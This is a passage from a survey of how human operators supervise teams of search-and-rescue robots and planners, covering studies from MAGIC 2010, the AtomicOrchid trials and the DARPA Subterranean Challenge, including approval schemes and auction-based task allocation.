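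Operators covered significantly more ground in the mixed search than in the manual one. They also tended to find more victims, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). In both searches, operators found significantly more victims than the robots did alone. The robots alone explored about as much ground as in the mixed search but found a median of only five victims.

The robots had no software for recognizing victims, so in the runs without an operator, Wang and Lewis counted a victim as found if it filled at least a ninth of the small camera image for at least two seconds. The result therefore depends partly on this rule. It suggests that having a person look at the pictures helped, but does not show that people were better at choosing where the robots should go.

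Participants could override the robots' plans. Six of the 14 trusted the robots and changed plans only when they had time to spare, while the other eight changed about half of the plans or more. The six found more victims, but they also reported being better at using the interface, so the study cannot show that leaving the robots alone was the reason.

Operators who switched between robots more often also found more victims, and in the mixed search the switching rate accounted for 54% of the variation in the number found. This is probably because an operator who checks each camera frequently misses less of what the moving robots pass. Approval requests that held the operator's attention on one robot could therefore make the operator miss victims on the other robots' cameras, though the experiment included no such requests.

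This result favours human involvement more than DEFACTO's did. Wang and Lewis suggest that DEFACTO's firefighting plans were too complex and interdependent for a person to follow. A search is easier to divide because the robots can handle most of the navigation while the operator looks for victims.

### Who should set the robots' autonomy

In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) raised the number of simulated robots to 200 and asked who should decide how independently the robots work. Participants had ten minutes to find five missing people in a wilderness. The robots reported objects they found, and the supervisor judged whether each came from a missing person's backpack.

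When the supervisor confirmed a backpack item, some robots switched from a broad sweep at 30-metre spacing to a search around the item at 6-metre spacing, which continued until someone was found. This change of task was permitted in advance, on condition that the supervisor confirmed the item.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the robots controlled all task changes, and the supervisor only classified objects. In the second, the supervisor controlled task changes by creating search areas and assigning robots to them. In the third, both could make changes, and a robot that finished an area assigned by the supervisor then chose its own next area.

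The first experiment, with 12 people, raised the number of irrelevant objects from 200 to 400. Supervisors took longer to classify what the robots found, but the search did not get significantly worse. The second experiment, with 18 people, used slower robots that were half as likely to spot an object, so choosing the right area mattered more.

| Result of the second experiment | Robots in control | Supervisor in control | Shared control |
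|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by probability of success | Third | Second | First (about 57%) |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Average wait for an object to be classified, in simulator steps | 163 | 923 | 550 |
| Time robots stood idle | None | 18% | None |

The probability of success estimates how well the robots searched the places where a missing person was likely to be. Shared control scored highest on this measure but tied with supervisor control on the number of people found. Both led to significantly more people being found than when the robots controlled themselves. Compared with supervisor control, then, letting the robots take the initiative mainly reduced the supervisor's work.

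Robots under supervisor control stood idle when the supervisor was busy, did not notice that the robots had finished, or had trouble finding them on the screen. Supervisors also tended to send distant robots when closer ones were free. Hardin and Goodrich concluded that shared control works if people and robots have complementary skills, the robots can make progress without waiting for an answer, and the operator can quickly understand and redirect many of them.

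Operators can also take on more robots than they can handle. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, had 16 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a building within eight minutes. Participants gained a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. Scores peaked between four and six robots. With eight, many operators sent too many robots in and spent the last minute ordering them out without objects. Three participants avoided this by leaving some robots unused.

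The researchers then used a computer model to calculate which robot the operator should attend to next. After a second user study, they advised that such a model should guide operators without dictating their choices, because small changes in the situation can make its predictions wrong.

### Fourteen real robots at MAGIC 2010

The US and Australian militaries sponsored MAGIC, the Multi-Autonomous Ground Robot International Challenge. In November 2010, five finalist teams explored a 500-by-500-metre showground in Adelaide, indoors and outdoors, looking for simulated bombs and hostile people. The task was military reconnaissance, but it shared problems with a disaster search, such as unfamiliar buildings and unreliable communications. Each team had two operators and lost points for the time they spent interacting with the robots, which gave them a reason to intervene less than they might have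 at a real incident.

The University of Michigan's team won the MAGIC 2010 competition with 14 robots, twice as many as any other team. Olson, Strom and colleagues explain in *Progress towards multi-robot reconnaissance and the MAGIC 2010 Competition* that a central computer built a shared map and assigned the exploration tasks. Unlike some robots in the later DARPA Subterranean Challenge, Michigan's robots did not bid for tasks. The planner chose each robot's destination on the edge of the explored area by weighing how much new ground the robot would see there against how far it had to travel.

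The robots had no copy of the overall plan. They received a destination by radio and found their own way to it, avoiding obstacles and known bombs. A robot that lost its link could continue its current trip but could not receive a new task. A status display warned the operators of long communication failures, who could then order another robot to stop exploring and act as a radio relay. The operators gave this order seven times during the contest.

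### What the MAGIC operators authorized

Under the contest rules, some robots explored while others, called disruptors, disarmed bombs by shining a laser pointer at them for 15 seconds. When an exploring robot reported a bomb, the planner immediately sent an available disruptor without operator approval. If an operator marked the report as a false alarm, the planner cancelled the trip. The rules required the operator's approval only before the disruptor began to disarm the bomb.

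Hostile people were harder to deal with because two exploring robots had to keep each one in view for 30 seconds. The team had not automated this, so an operator took robots off exploration and positioned them by direct command. The operator in charge of tasks gave these orders during the three phases of the contest:

| Order | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a point | 405 | 267 | 142 |
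| Pause | 60 | 68 | 21 |
| Disarm a bomb | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Neutralize a hostile person | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Act as a radio relay | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Only 11 of the 993 orders were to disarm a bomb, the one step that required approval. Most were orders to drive to a point. The total overstates how many decisions the operators made, since one route could consist of several points. According to Olson and colleagues, the driving orders mostly positioned robots near targets or sent them back to places they had already seen, which helped the software line up the shared map. In phase 1, one robot's severe position error corrupted the map, and the operators paused the whole team while they repaired it.

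The robots covered 59% of their total distance on automatically assigned tasks in phase 1, 79% in phase 2 and 16% in phase 3. In phase 3, a hostile person and a bystander blocked the way in, and the team would have lost all its points for that phase if a bystander had died. The operators held most of the robots back while trying to position a few, and time ran out. The robots spent about 88% of the phase paused or idle.

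Automatically assigned tasks made up similar shares of the distance the robots travelled and of their working time. Olson and colleagues took this as evidence that the software assigned tasks as effectively as people did. The comparison is weak, because the operators usually took over when a robot was in trouble or needed careful positioning. Distance is also a poor measure of whether a robot went to the right place. In the logs, automatic assignment worked for much of the routine exploration, and the operators took over when the situation became dangerous.

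### What the Michigan team wanted to change

The team's most specific advice was to have the planner send robots back to known places whenever the map needed correcting. The team estimated that this would have significantly reduced the task operator's work. It also called for more reliable communications and a systematic study of how to combine human and automatic task assignment.

In *Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams*, Olson, Strom and colleagues (2013) put most emphasis on the shared map. An early version of their system showed a separate map for each robot, and operators could not effectively handle more than five or six robots that way. At the contest, the second operator checked the shared map for distortions and undid the software's mistakes, so the operator assigning tasks could see where the robots were in relation to one another. Without an accurate shared map,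 an operator would struggle to judge which robot to take off its task.

The team did not settle how many robots one operator should supervise, but expected the number to depend on how reliable the robots are and how much they can do by themselves. With its own 14 robots, the team had needed a second person to handle the map, and the task operator still gave an average of 4.25 orders a minute.

### Interrupting a plan without starting again

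In *A Mechanism for Smoothly Handling Human Interrupts in Team Oriented Plans*, Farinelli, Marchi and colleagues (2015) worked on how a robot can rejoin a team plan after an operator pulls it out. Their robots were small boats that take measurements in lakes and rivers. The operator chooses the boats and the places to visit, and an auction assigns each place to the boat with the shortest route to it. Previously, if a boat needed a new battery or a larger vessel came too close, the operator usually had to abort the plan, deal with the problem and start again.

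The researchers wrote the plan as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from one stage to the next. Each boat has a token. When the operator interrupts a boat, its token moves to a side plan, such as driving to a charging station, and then returns to the main plan. The boat keeps its list of places to visit, and the other boats carry on working. A second kind of interrupt sends every boat to a safe position until the operator lets them continue.

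The operator's interrupt is a direct command, but the designers decide beforehand how the boats respond and where they rejoin the plan. Designers can also use the planning language to reserve a decision during the mission for the operator, have the software make it when a timer runs out, or have the software make it immediately. The experiments did not compare these options.

In simulations by Farinelli and colleagues, interrupts cut mission time by 6% to 48% and operator actions by 64% to 80% across the eight combinations tested. The baseline was an operator who aborted the whole plan whenever one boat needed a battery, left the other boats idle during the change and then re-entered all the unvisited places. Both of the largest savings came with three boats, 30 places to visit and a 20-second battery change. The time saving fell to 26% with a 10-second change, and to 27% with five boats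 and a 20-second change.

Much of the time saving came from keeping the other boats working. The researchers acknowledge that an operator could have restarted those boats during the battery change, losing less time but taking more actions. When an alarm stopped every boat, interrupts made no significant difference to mission time but still cut the operator's actions by 16% to 68%.

The operator was simulated too, and always triggered the right interrupt for the right boat. The simulation counted mouse clicks but not the time a person needs to make them, so avoiding a restart might save a real operator more time than the simulation showed. A real operator might also notice a low battery too late or call back the wrong boat, and the experiment did not test how well the plan would recover from such mistakes.

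## Disaster exercises in which people approved a planner's assignments, 2009–2019

The most detailed tests of approval before action in this period used people in place of robots. In the AtomicOrchid field trials, software assigned rescue tasks to players, who carried them out on foot on a university campus. At first, the players could accept or refuse each assignment. In a later version, a headquarters had to approve each assignment before it reached them. Players then accepted and completed far more of their assignments, but they rescued about the same share of the targets.

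Operators of disaster-response robots rarely had individual proposals to approve or reject in these years. They mostly commanded the robots directly or gave permission in advance, and researchers tested two of the most ambitious designs only in simulation.

### A planner that gave orders to people

AtomicOrchid is a game from ORCHID, a British research project on teams of people and software agents. Players have 30 minutes to carry targets to safety before an imaginary radioactive cloud covers an area of 400 by 400 metres. Each target needs two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter for an injured person. Players' phones show the radiation at their location, but only headquarters can see the whole cloud.

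*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues) reports on three sessions with eight players each, mostly students. One session had no planner. In the other two, the planner sent each pair a task by phone, and either player could reject it. A member of the research team ran headquarters and could watch the planner's assignments, but could influence them only by sending the players text messages.

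When a player rejected a task, the planner ruled that player out for that task and issued a new plan. Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues point out in *Agile planning for real-world disaster response* (2015) that simply replanning after every rejection is inefficient. The planner therefore first calculated the best plan assuming everyone would agree, then used that result to prepare alternatives for different combinations of players who might refuse.

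Players rescued 8 of 16 targets in the session without the planner, and 12 and 11 in the two sessions with it. Their average final health was 40 out of 100 without the planner, and 91 and 72 with it. There were only three sessions, each with different players, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups.

How instructions reached the players probably mattered too. In the session without a planner, the commander texted 43 assignments. Players discussed only 15 of them, and just two led to a completed rescue. The planner's messages had a button for accepting or rejecting, and players accepted 24 assignments and rejected 11. Another 17 got no answer, or an answer from only one of the two players, but players still completed six of those, so a missing answer did not always mean refusal.

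### Why players refused to change task

Players rarely objected to a new task once they had finished the old one. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues report in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (2017) that pairs who stayed together followed 21 of the 23 assignments they received after finishing a task. Players complied half the time when they had finished a task but had to find new partners, and 22% of the time when the planner interrupted a task in progress. Interruptions accounted for 10 of the 11 explicit rejections.

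Players were more likely to reject an assignment when the suggested partner was far away. The partner was 12 metres away on average in assignments that players accepted and 86 metres away in those they rejected. Players followed only one of the 17 assignments that paired them with someone far away.

In one case, two players were walking towards a target when the planner assigned one of them to a different target with a new partner. Six seconds later it changed both the target and the partner again. The other player asked whether the planner knew they were already on a task, then found that he had no assignment. After some argument, he followed his former partner towards the new partner.

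A robot would not feel awkward about leaving a teammate, so these refusal rates do not carry over to robots. However, an interrupted robot also leaves work half done, and a robot that depended on it may have to stop. The planner optimized for rescuing many targets with little travel, but did not account for the trouble of breaking up a pair. It also withdrew 20 assignments as it replanned, so a refusal could change the work of players elsewhere. Fischer and colleagues recommended showing players how their refusal would disrupt the other teams.

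Headquarters could see bad assignments but could not reliably override them. It sent 16 messages about assignments, five of which contradicted the planner, and players carried out only five of the 16.

### Giving headquarters the final decision

For the next version, the researchers gave headquarters a screen for approving assignments. One person pressed a button to request a plan, which appeared as a list of proposed assignments. That person could approve the list, drag players or targets to different places in it, or tick a box to keep an existing assignment and request a new plan that included it. A second person watched the map. Players received assignments only after headquarters approved them, and if a player rejected a task, headquarters decided whether to change it.

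The planner proposed 45 assignments over two sessions. Headquarters approved 34 unchanged and intervened in the other 11. It also created five assignments of its own, so players received 39 in all.

| Result | Players could refuse, headquarters watched | Headquarters approved first |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by players | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Explicitly rejected by players | 11 | 1 |
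| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (72%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The counts come from Fischer and colleagues, except for the split between rejected and unanswered assignments in the first version. That split comes from Ramchurn and colleagues, whose total is one higher.

The rises in acceptance and completion were statistically significant, but Fischer and colleagues caution that the players and parts of the interface had also changed. For instance, the phones now showed each task on a map. The percentages were also calculated from different sets of proposals, because headquarters removed some poor ones in the second version before anyone could refuse them. In the first version, every poor proposal reached the players and counted as a failure if they ignored it.

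The last row is the better measure of whether approval helped the rescue as a whole, and it barely changed. Headquarters seems to have spared players much confusion and argument without getting more targets to safety. That could still be useful in a longer operation, where responders may stop reading orders if too many are pointless.

### Good approvals, bad edits

Headquarters approved some assignments almost immediately because it had already made the same decision. In one exchange, its two members agreed where a pair should go next while the pair was still carrying its previous target. When the planner proposed the same destination about a minute and a half later, they approved it within two seconds. An operator who has been following a robot's progress could answer a request just as quickly, but probably not an operator who is returning to that robot after dealing with three others.

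On another occasion, the planner proposed a new task for two players who were already on their way to a target, because one of them had not pressed "accept" and the software counted the pair as free. The person at headquarters could see them moving, protected their current task and asked for another plan. The players never knew about the correction, which took 24 seconds from the first request to the final approval.

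Editing the plan also did harm. At the start of one session, while all the players stood idle, a headquarters player called the first plan stupid and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud. This took about half a minute. Headquarters later had to cancel two of the assignments, two players "died" in the radiation, and only one of the three new assignments succeeded. The planner modelled how the cloud would spread, but its screen displayed no warning about the edit's possible consequences.

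In the first of these two interventions, the person had information that the planner lacked, while in the second the planner had the better information. Fischer and colleagues proposed that the software simulate an edited plan and point out likely problems before anyone approves it. They also suggested showing headquarters the later steps of the plan, since people were already thinking beyond the next task.

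Headquarters sometimes approved assignments quickly and without discussion, and broke up teams unnecessarily as a result. The researchers saw this as complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right. Requiring closer checks might catch more mistakes, but it would take time and could overload the person doing the checking.

### From people to drones

In another ORCHID paper, *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues compared two ways of allocating search tasks to drones, with 40 participants in a laboratory. Participants assigned the tasks by hand in one, and in the other they could check and edit an allocation computed by an algorithm. With the algorithm, they had a lower workload and replanned better, for example when a drone dropped out.

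This laboratory study is closer to a robot rescue than AtomicOrchid is, because drones do not negotiate with their partners. It also suggests that a computed proposal is most useful when losing one drone can affect several assignments at once, since an operator who starts with a workable plan has fewer assignments to rebuild. But a laboratory leaves out much of what makes approval difficult in the field, including messages that never arrive.

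*A disaster response system based on human-agent collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project later combined its drone coordination and its planning for responders in a single system. The system also tracked the origin of the information that people and software shared. Such a record could help analysts establish afterwards what information an operator had when they approved a task, which a simple log of button presses would not show.

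People can also stay in charge of a planner by setting limits in advance instead of approving every assignment. *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance* describes an approach in which people wrote a strategy that limited which agents, again human responders, could pursue which goals. The software then made the assignments as events unfolded. Teams using this method did better than both a well-trained team with radios and a conventional command centre and a team with a different kind of software support. Most of the goals became known only during the mission, so by writing the strategy, people gave advance permission for assignments they could not yet list.

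### How the Situated Decision Process changes a goal

The US Naval Research Laboratory's Situated Decision Process applied a similar division of labour to a team of drones and ground vehicles. The operator set goals and limits, and the software decided how the team should pursue them. The system was meant for a base near a disaster area, from which the robots would survey damage, find usable roads and relay communications.

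Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (2014), set out the underlying model, in which each goal passes through a series of stages. For a survey of a damaged airport, they would run as follows:

1. The goal enters the system with its constraints, such as a deadline.
2. The software selects it from the goals that are waiting, after checking that the team has the resources.
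3. It generates several possible plans, perhaps using one vehicle or two.
4. It commits to one of these plans.
5. It dispatches the plan to the vehicles and sets out how quickly the survey should progress.
6. It monitors the survey and evaluates any event that might affect it.

If the survey falls behind, the software has several possible responses. Only some of them amount to a task reallocation.

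| Response | What might happen to a late airport survey | Does a robot change task? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The vehicle carries on because the delay does not matter | No |
| Adjust expectations | The software expects slower progress from now on | No |
| Repair the plan | The vehicle gets more time | No |
| Make a new plan | A second vehicle may join the survey | Possibly |
| Defer the goal | The vehicle leaves the survey for later | Yes |
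| Replace the goal | The vehicle abandons the survey for something else | Yes |

The operator mainly supplies goals and constraints at the start, but can send further commands later. In the design that Aha describes, these go to a mission manager, the software component that carries out the steps above. Other components turn its plan into a schedule and assign commands to individual vehicles. The design does not require the operator to confirm a deferred or replaced goal, so the software makes those changes by advance permission, within the operator's limits.

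Each vehicle also follows rules that the software generates from a formal specification. The specification uses a mathematical language for describing sequences of events to define what must always be true and what must eventually happen. For example, a vehicle low on fuel abandons its task and returns to base. The method guarantees that the generated rules satisfy the specification, but Roberts and colleagues note that the vehicles behave correctly only if the specification is not violated during the mission. The guarantee also does not cover priorities that the operator forgot to include.

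In their model, Roberts and colleagues propose giving each goal an "inertia" value, a bias against changing its status once the system has committed resources to it. This bears directly on the complaints from AtomicOrchid, because a planner with such a term would need a stronger reason to interrupt a pair halfway to a target than to redirect one that had just finished. Too much inertia, though, would keep a robot on a routine survey when someone nearby needed help.

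The laboratory tested a version of the system called GRIM in simulation. Two vehicles had to survey an airport and two office buildings, find an important local figure and establish communications. The software measured progress by how much of the search route remained. GRIM completed fewer goals when the researchers disabled some of its ways of dealing with problems. This result supports letting software revise its plans when conditions change, but it does not show whether an operator would have agreed with the revisions.

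The same group built the underwater vehicle that broke off its survey when it detected sonar. The vehicle responded correctly in all six trials in the water, but the other vessel and the sonar that prompted the change were simulated.

Aha also argues for robots that can object to an order while the operator is available, for instance because they have information the operator lacks. The operator would then have to consider objections as well as proposals. The RIAACT simulations had shown that whether such a disagreement is worth raising can depend on how long it takes to settle.

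### Robots that generated goals at a shipboard fire

In a demonstration with a simulated fire aboard a US Navy ship, the humanoid robot Nexi and a team of robot helicopters searched for survivors and guided them to safety while a remote operator supervised. The operator could set goals for the team on a screen, and the robots generated some of their own goals based on what they observed or on their contact with victims. The robots handled the details of navigation themselves and reported their position, task status and important observations.

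The robots could also ask the operator for help with recognition, such as confirming a victim's location from a partial identification. As in the simulated wilderness search with the backpack items, the operator only identifies what a robot has found, but the answer can change the robots' tasks if the software is set up to act on it.

A demonstration can show that such an arrangement works at least once, but not how often robots would create unnecessary goals or how many requests an operator could answer during a real fire.

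### Exercises with European firefighters

The EU-funded project NIFTi and its successor, TRADR, developed robots with fire and rescue services and tried them in realistic exercises. For a staged tunnel accident, NIFTi placed a mission commander and the ground robots' operators in a command post, and a drone operator at the scene. The robots were partly autonomous, but people directed the exploration, so this was much closer to commanding the robots directly than to approving a planner's assignments.

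TRADR turned to industrial accidents and to missions of many trips over hours or days. During such missions, people change shifts and robots return with information that alters the next trip. An informal understanding between one operator and one robot is then not enough, because the next operator may not know about it. TRADR also sent robots to Amatrice after the 2016 earthquake.

Researchers in the project worked on making such understandings explicit through work agreements between people and robots. An agreement states what a team member may, must or must not do in certain circumstances. For example, it might require a robot to report a possible victim immediately, allow it to move closer for a better view and forbid it to leave its assigned area without the operator's consent. The second rule gives permission in advance, while the third requires approval before the robot acts. A team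 can therefore choose a different form of authority for each kind of decision, and an incoming operator can read the rules at the start of a shift.

### Changing the task of a robot beyond radio range

*An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes a scenario in which a team explores several square kilometres after an earthquake, flood or wildfire. The area has only a few widely spaced radio beacons, and a robot must travel to one to exchange messages with its supervisors.

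Before a robot leaves, the supervisors give it a long set of conditional instructions, which is a form of advance permission. If another robot returns with news that makes those instructions unsuitable, the supervisors can send an available robot to find the first one and replace its instructions. The new instructions are still a direct command, although a robot delivers them instead of a radio message.

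Supervisors working under pressure can easily overlook the consequences of their orders. The alert software turns each robot's instructions into a diagram of possible tasks and the conditions for moving between them. It then simulates the mission many times from the latest known information. The supervisors choose which problems the software should warn them about, such as two robots missing a planned meeting, a robot entering an area that has become dangerous, or too many robots exploring the same place. They also set how likely a problem must be before the software issues an alert.

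In one simulated mission, one robot's breakdown reduced another's chance of making a planned meeting by up to 41%, depending on where and when the breakdown happened. A supervisor might not see that connection from a map of the robots' last known positions.

In another example, the supervisor instructed a robot to explore and to help any disabled robot it met, but left out the condition that nobody had already tried to help that robot. After a failed attempt, the robot would resume exploring, immediately detect the same disabled robot and try again. It could waste a great deal of time or break down itself.

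This loop was so unlikely that ordinary random simulation needed thousands of runs to find it. The researchers instead forced the events that could start it, such as a nearby breakdown, and corrected for how rare they were:

P(loop) = P(loop given the starting events) × P(starting events)

This method estimated the probability at 0.00013 from 500 runs. The ordinary method gave 0.00015 from 20,000 runs, in which the event occurred only three times. The two results are close, but three occurrences are too few to show that either estimate is precise.

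The software can answer some questions without using probabilities. Suppose a robot's instructions take it through areas 1 and 2 and then, after a certain event, on to areas 3 and 4. If supervisors know that it has reached area 3, and no other robot can bring it new orders, it will not go back to help a robot stranded in area 2. The software can establish this by tracing the possible paths through the instructions. The software can also rule out the robot arriving in time if it is too far away to do so even at top speed.

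Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested the alerts in their own simulator and left a study with human supervisors for later. They also had not yet worked out how to choose sensible alert thresholds. Alerts for every remote possibility would add to the supervisors' workload, while a high threshold could suppress the alert for a rare but serious failure.

The supervisors must also make the hardest decision themselves, because the alert warns of a problem but does not propose which robot should give up its task to deal with it. A robot sent as a messenger stops its own work and may have to search for the robot it is meant to redirect. Until they meet, the other robot keeps following its old instructions, which may take it further from where the messenger is looking.

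## How teams in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge divided authority, 2018–2021

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge put real robots in a position similar to the simulated earthquake scenario, in which supervisors send one robot to find another beyond radio range. Teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels and caves to look for objects, and a single person at the entrance supervised them whenever the radio link allowed.

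CSIRO Data61, CoSTAR, MARBLE and CERBERUS, four of the eight teams in the final, published detailed accounts of their designs. None of the designs required a robot that was already exploring to get approval before changing task. The designs differed in which changes the robots could make on their own and in what happened when the supervisor disagreed.

### One supervisor and one hour

The challenge held a round in mine tunnels in August 2019 and another in urban underground structures in February 2020. The final, in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021, combined tunnels, urban structures and caves on one course. Teams searched for artifacts such as backpacks, phones or mannequins standing in for survivors. A team earned a point for each report that gave the right type of artifact and a position within 5 metres of the true one (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022, *Team CERBERUS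 Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*).

In the final's deciding run, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 artifacts. Teams could submit at most 40 reports, including wrong ones, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The earlier rounds allowed 25 reports for 20 artifacts, according to *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021). Nobody had a map of the course or could enter it beforehand.

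Only the supervisor could communicate with the robots once they were inside the course. According to *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022), four more people could help set up the robots at the final, but they could not see the wireless data or use the controls. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) explains that this pit crew could touch the robots only in a marked staging area. A robot that fell over deep in the course therefore had to get up by itself or stay there.

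Even with relays, robots usually had radio contact only near the entrance. Reports of finds counted only if they reached the base station before time ran out. A robot therefore had to go far enough to find something new but still report it in time, and teams had to decide who would judge when it should turn around.

DARPA's rules did not prohibit teams from making each robot propose its task changes and wait for approval. But this would have added to the work of the supervisor, who was already checking artifact reports because each wrong one used up an attempt. A robot out of communication range would also have had to drive back to request approval. All four teams kept a person's approval for artifact reports, which could earn points but did not assign robots to new tasks.

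### How CSIRO Data61's robots traded tasks

The CSIRO Data61 team consisted of Australia's national science agency, the drone company Emesent and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Its tracked and legged robots divided the work by auction and could switch tasks without needing the supervisor's approval. The supervisor launched the team's drones, which then explored independently of the auction.

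*Dynamic Task Allocation Approaches for Coordinated Exploration of Subterranean Environments*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, describes an auction with no auctioneer. Each robot keeps its own list of every known task, its current owner and the winning bid. It broadcasts its bids, and every robot that receives them applies the same rules to determine the winner. The base station also keeps a list and relays bids, but never bids itself. If a rockfall or a bend cuts off two robots from the rest, they can continue the auction between themselves.

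There were four types of task:

- Explore: investigate a boundary between ground the robots have mapped as passable and unknown space.
- Synchronize: drive back towards the base station until the robot and the base hold the same data.
- Drop a relay: place a radio relay at a chosen spot.
- Go to: drive to a chosen spot.

The robots generated the exploring and synchronizing tasks, while only the supervisor could create the other two. The team had built software to choose relay positions automatically but did not use it in the competition, because a badly placed relay could block a narrow passage. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) breaks a relay drop into three steps: the robot drives to the spot, releases the relay and moves away to avoid hitting it.

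A robot plans a short sequence of tasks, called a bundle, and values it with a formula that makes later rewards worth less:

S = Σ c(j) × λ^t(j)

Here c(j) is the reward for task j, t(j) is the time the robot expects to take to finish task j and all the tasks before it, and λ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The robot's bid for a new task is the amount the task would add to S at the best place in the sequence.

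Suppose a task is worth 10, takes no time once a robot arrives, and the discount is 0.995 per second. An idle robot 60 seconds away bids 10 × 0.995^60, or about 7.4, and one 120 seconds away bids about 5.5, so the closer robot wins. In competition, the team used 0.774 per minute, or about 0.996 per second, which would raise the bids to 7.7 and 6.0.

The closer robot can lose if it already has work. For example, it might be heading for another task worth 10, which is 90 seconds away in the opposite direction and would be worth 6.4 by the time it arrived. If it went to the new task first, it would gain 7.4 there but reach the old one only after 210 seconds, when it would be worth 3.5. The new task would therefore add only 4.5 to its total, and the idle robot would win with its bid of 5.5.

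This calculation partly addresses the complaint from the AtomicOrchid trials that the planner interrupted work in progress without accounting for the disruption. The calculation includes the delay to the robot's other tasks, but not the effect on a person or robot waiting for the result.

### When a robot switches

A robot can give up a task it has already started if it finds a better one, and another robot can take the task from it with a higher bid. A robot with a full bundle keeps checking whether it would gain by dropping the last task in its sequence and inserting a different one anywhere in the sequence, including at the front. It makes the exchange only if the total improves by more than a small threshold, so it doesn't switch back and forth over trivial differences.

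If a robot makes no progress on a task for too long, the software counts the attempt as a failure, releases the task and blocks it for a period that doubles with each failure. A robot that cannot get through a doorway therefore tries something else but may come back later, perhaps from a better angle.

The designers also adjusted the rewards for exploring to spread the robots out. A task became more attractive if it lay deeper in the course than the robot, and less attractive if it was close to another robot's exploration or shared much of the same route from the entrance. The software counted each adjustment as a longer or shorter journey. The team had dropped the common practice of giving larger rewards for larger unexplored spaces, because those rewards drew robots out of narrow tunnels and past small doorways towards the nearest open area.

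O'Brien and colleagues tested the allocation without an operator in simulated 30-minute missions with four robots. When robots had to return after 15 minutes out of contact, those that only shared their maps covered an average of 37.0% of a large, branching tunnel network. Adding both the auction and the spreading rules raised this to 45.9%. In the simulated urban and cave courses, the difference was less than two percentage points.

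### Which message wins

Robots that lose contact can easily end up with contradictory lists. When a robot receives a message about a task, it checks four rules in order and updates its own entry if one of them applies:

1. The message reports that the task has ended.
2. The message contains a more recent manual assignment by the operator.
3. Both the message and the robot's own list give the task an owner, and the message contains a higher bid.
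4. The message contains a more recent change to the task's auction information.

A manual assignment therefore beats any robot's bid, however high. If two bids are equal, the alphabetical order of the robots' names decides.

The robots use timestamps to settle the remaining conflicts because they often cannot establish what happened. For example, one robot's list may show a second robot working on a task, while a third robot reports that nobody owns it. The second robot may have released the task, or the third may never have received word that the second had started it. The robots keep the newer entry, so their lists agree, but that entry may be wrong. A robot that wrongly loses a task can immediately bid for it again.

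### An order that reaches only one robot

Chen, O'Brien and colleagues describe the supervisor's side of this system in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*. Tasks appear as pins on a 3D map, and the supervisor can right-click one to assign, unassign or cancel it. The supervisor can reassign a task to another robot even if the first robot is already carrying it out. If the first robot is out of contact, however, it will not receive the order.

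In a hypothetical case, the supervisor creates a go-to task worth 10 at a junction, and two idle robots bid for it. One needs 60 seconds to get there and the other needs 120. The faster robot wins, sets off and loses contact. After 20 seconds, the supervisor gives the task to the slower robot, which is still in contact and carries radio relays that the supervisor would like to have at the junction.

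| Time since the auction | Faster robot | Slower robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Wins with a bid of 7.4, sets off and loses contact | Loses with a bid of 5.5 and waits |
| 20 seconds | Does not receive the new assignment and drives on | Receives the assignment and sets off |
| 40 seconds, if the robots can exchange messages again | Gives up the task 20 seconds short of the junction | Keeps the task, with 100 seconds to go |
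| 60 seconds, if they still cannot | Reaches the junction and marks the task complete on its own list | Keeps driving |
| 90 seconds, if messages get through only now | Reports the task complete | Drops the task 50 seconds short of the junction |

If the new manual assignment arrives at 40 seconds, the faster robot gives up the task to the slower one, even though it could now bid about 9.0 and the slower robot only 6.1. The faster robot cannot win the task back by bidding, because the check for a manual assignment comes before the comparison of bids, so it moves on to another task. The slower robot gets there later than the faster one would have, but it is the one carrying the relays.

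If the supervisor assigns the slower robot to the junction after the faster one has reached it, the slower robot does not go. Completion of a task overrides even a manual assignment, so the slower robot moves on to other work without delivering its relays. The supervisor has to create another task to send it there. The rules prevent robots from repeating completed work, but they provide no way to record that the supervisor wanted a particular robot to do it.

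The conflict may also continue briefly after the radio link is restored. Robots broadcast changes as they happen, but in competition they repeated the full list only every 30 seconds. A robot that had missed a change might drive on for another half a minute before receiving the correction, which in this example is long enough for the faster robot to finish.

The interface shows how long ago the base station last received a message from each robot, so the supervisor can judge whether an order is likely to arrive. It also shows which robot owns a task and what it bid, but not why the robot chose that task. Chen and colleagues proposed adding an explanation, so that operators would not have to guess whether a choice came from a priority region, a manual assignment or a conflict with another robot.

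### Steering robots without choosing every task

The supervisor could also influence many tasks at once by changing their priority. Adjusting individual rewards during a mission would have been laborious, so each bid had a priority level, and the software treated a higher level as an infinitely larger reward. A robot would therefore do a high-priority task with a reward of 1 before an ordinary task with a reward of 1,000.

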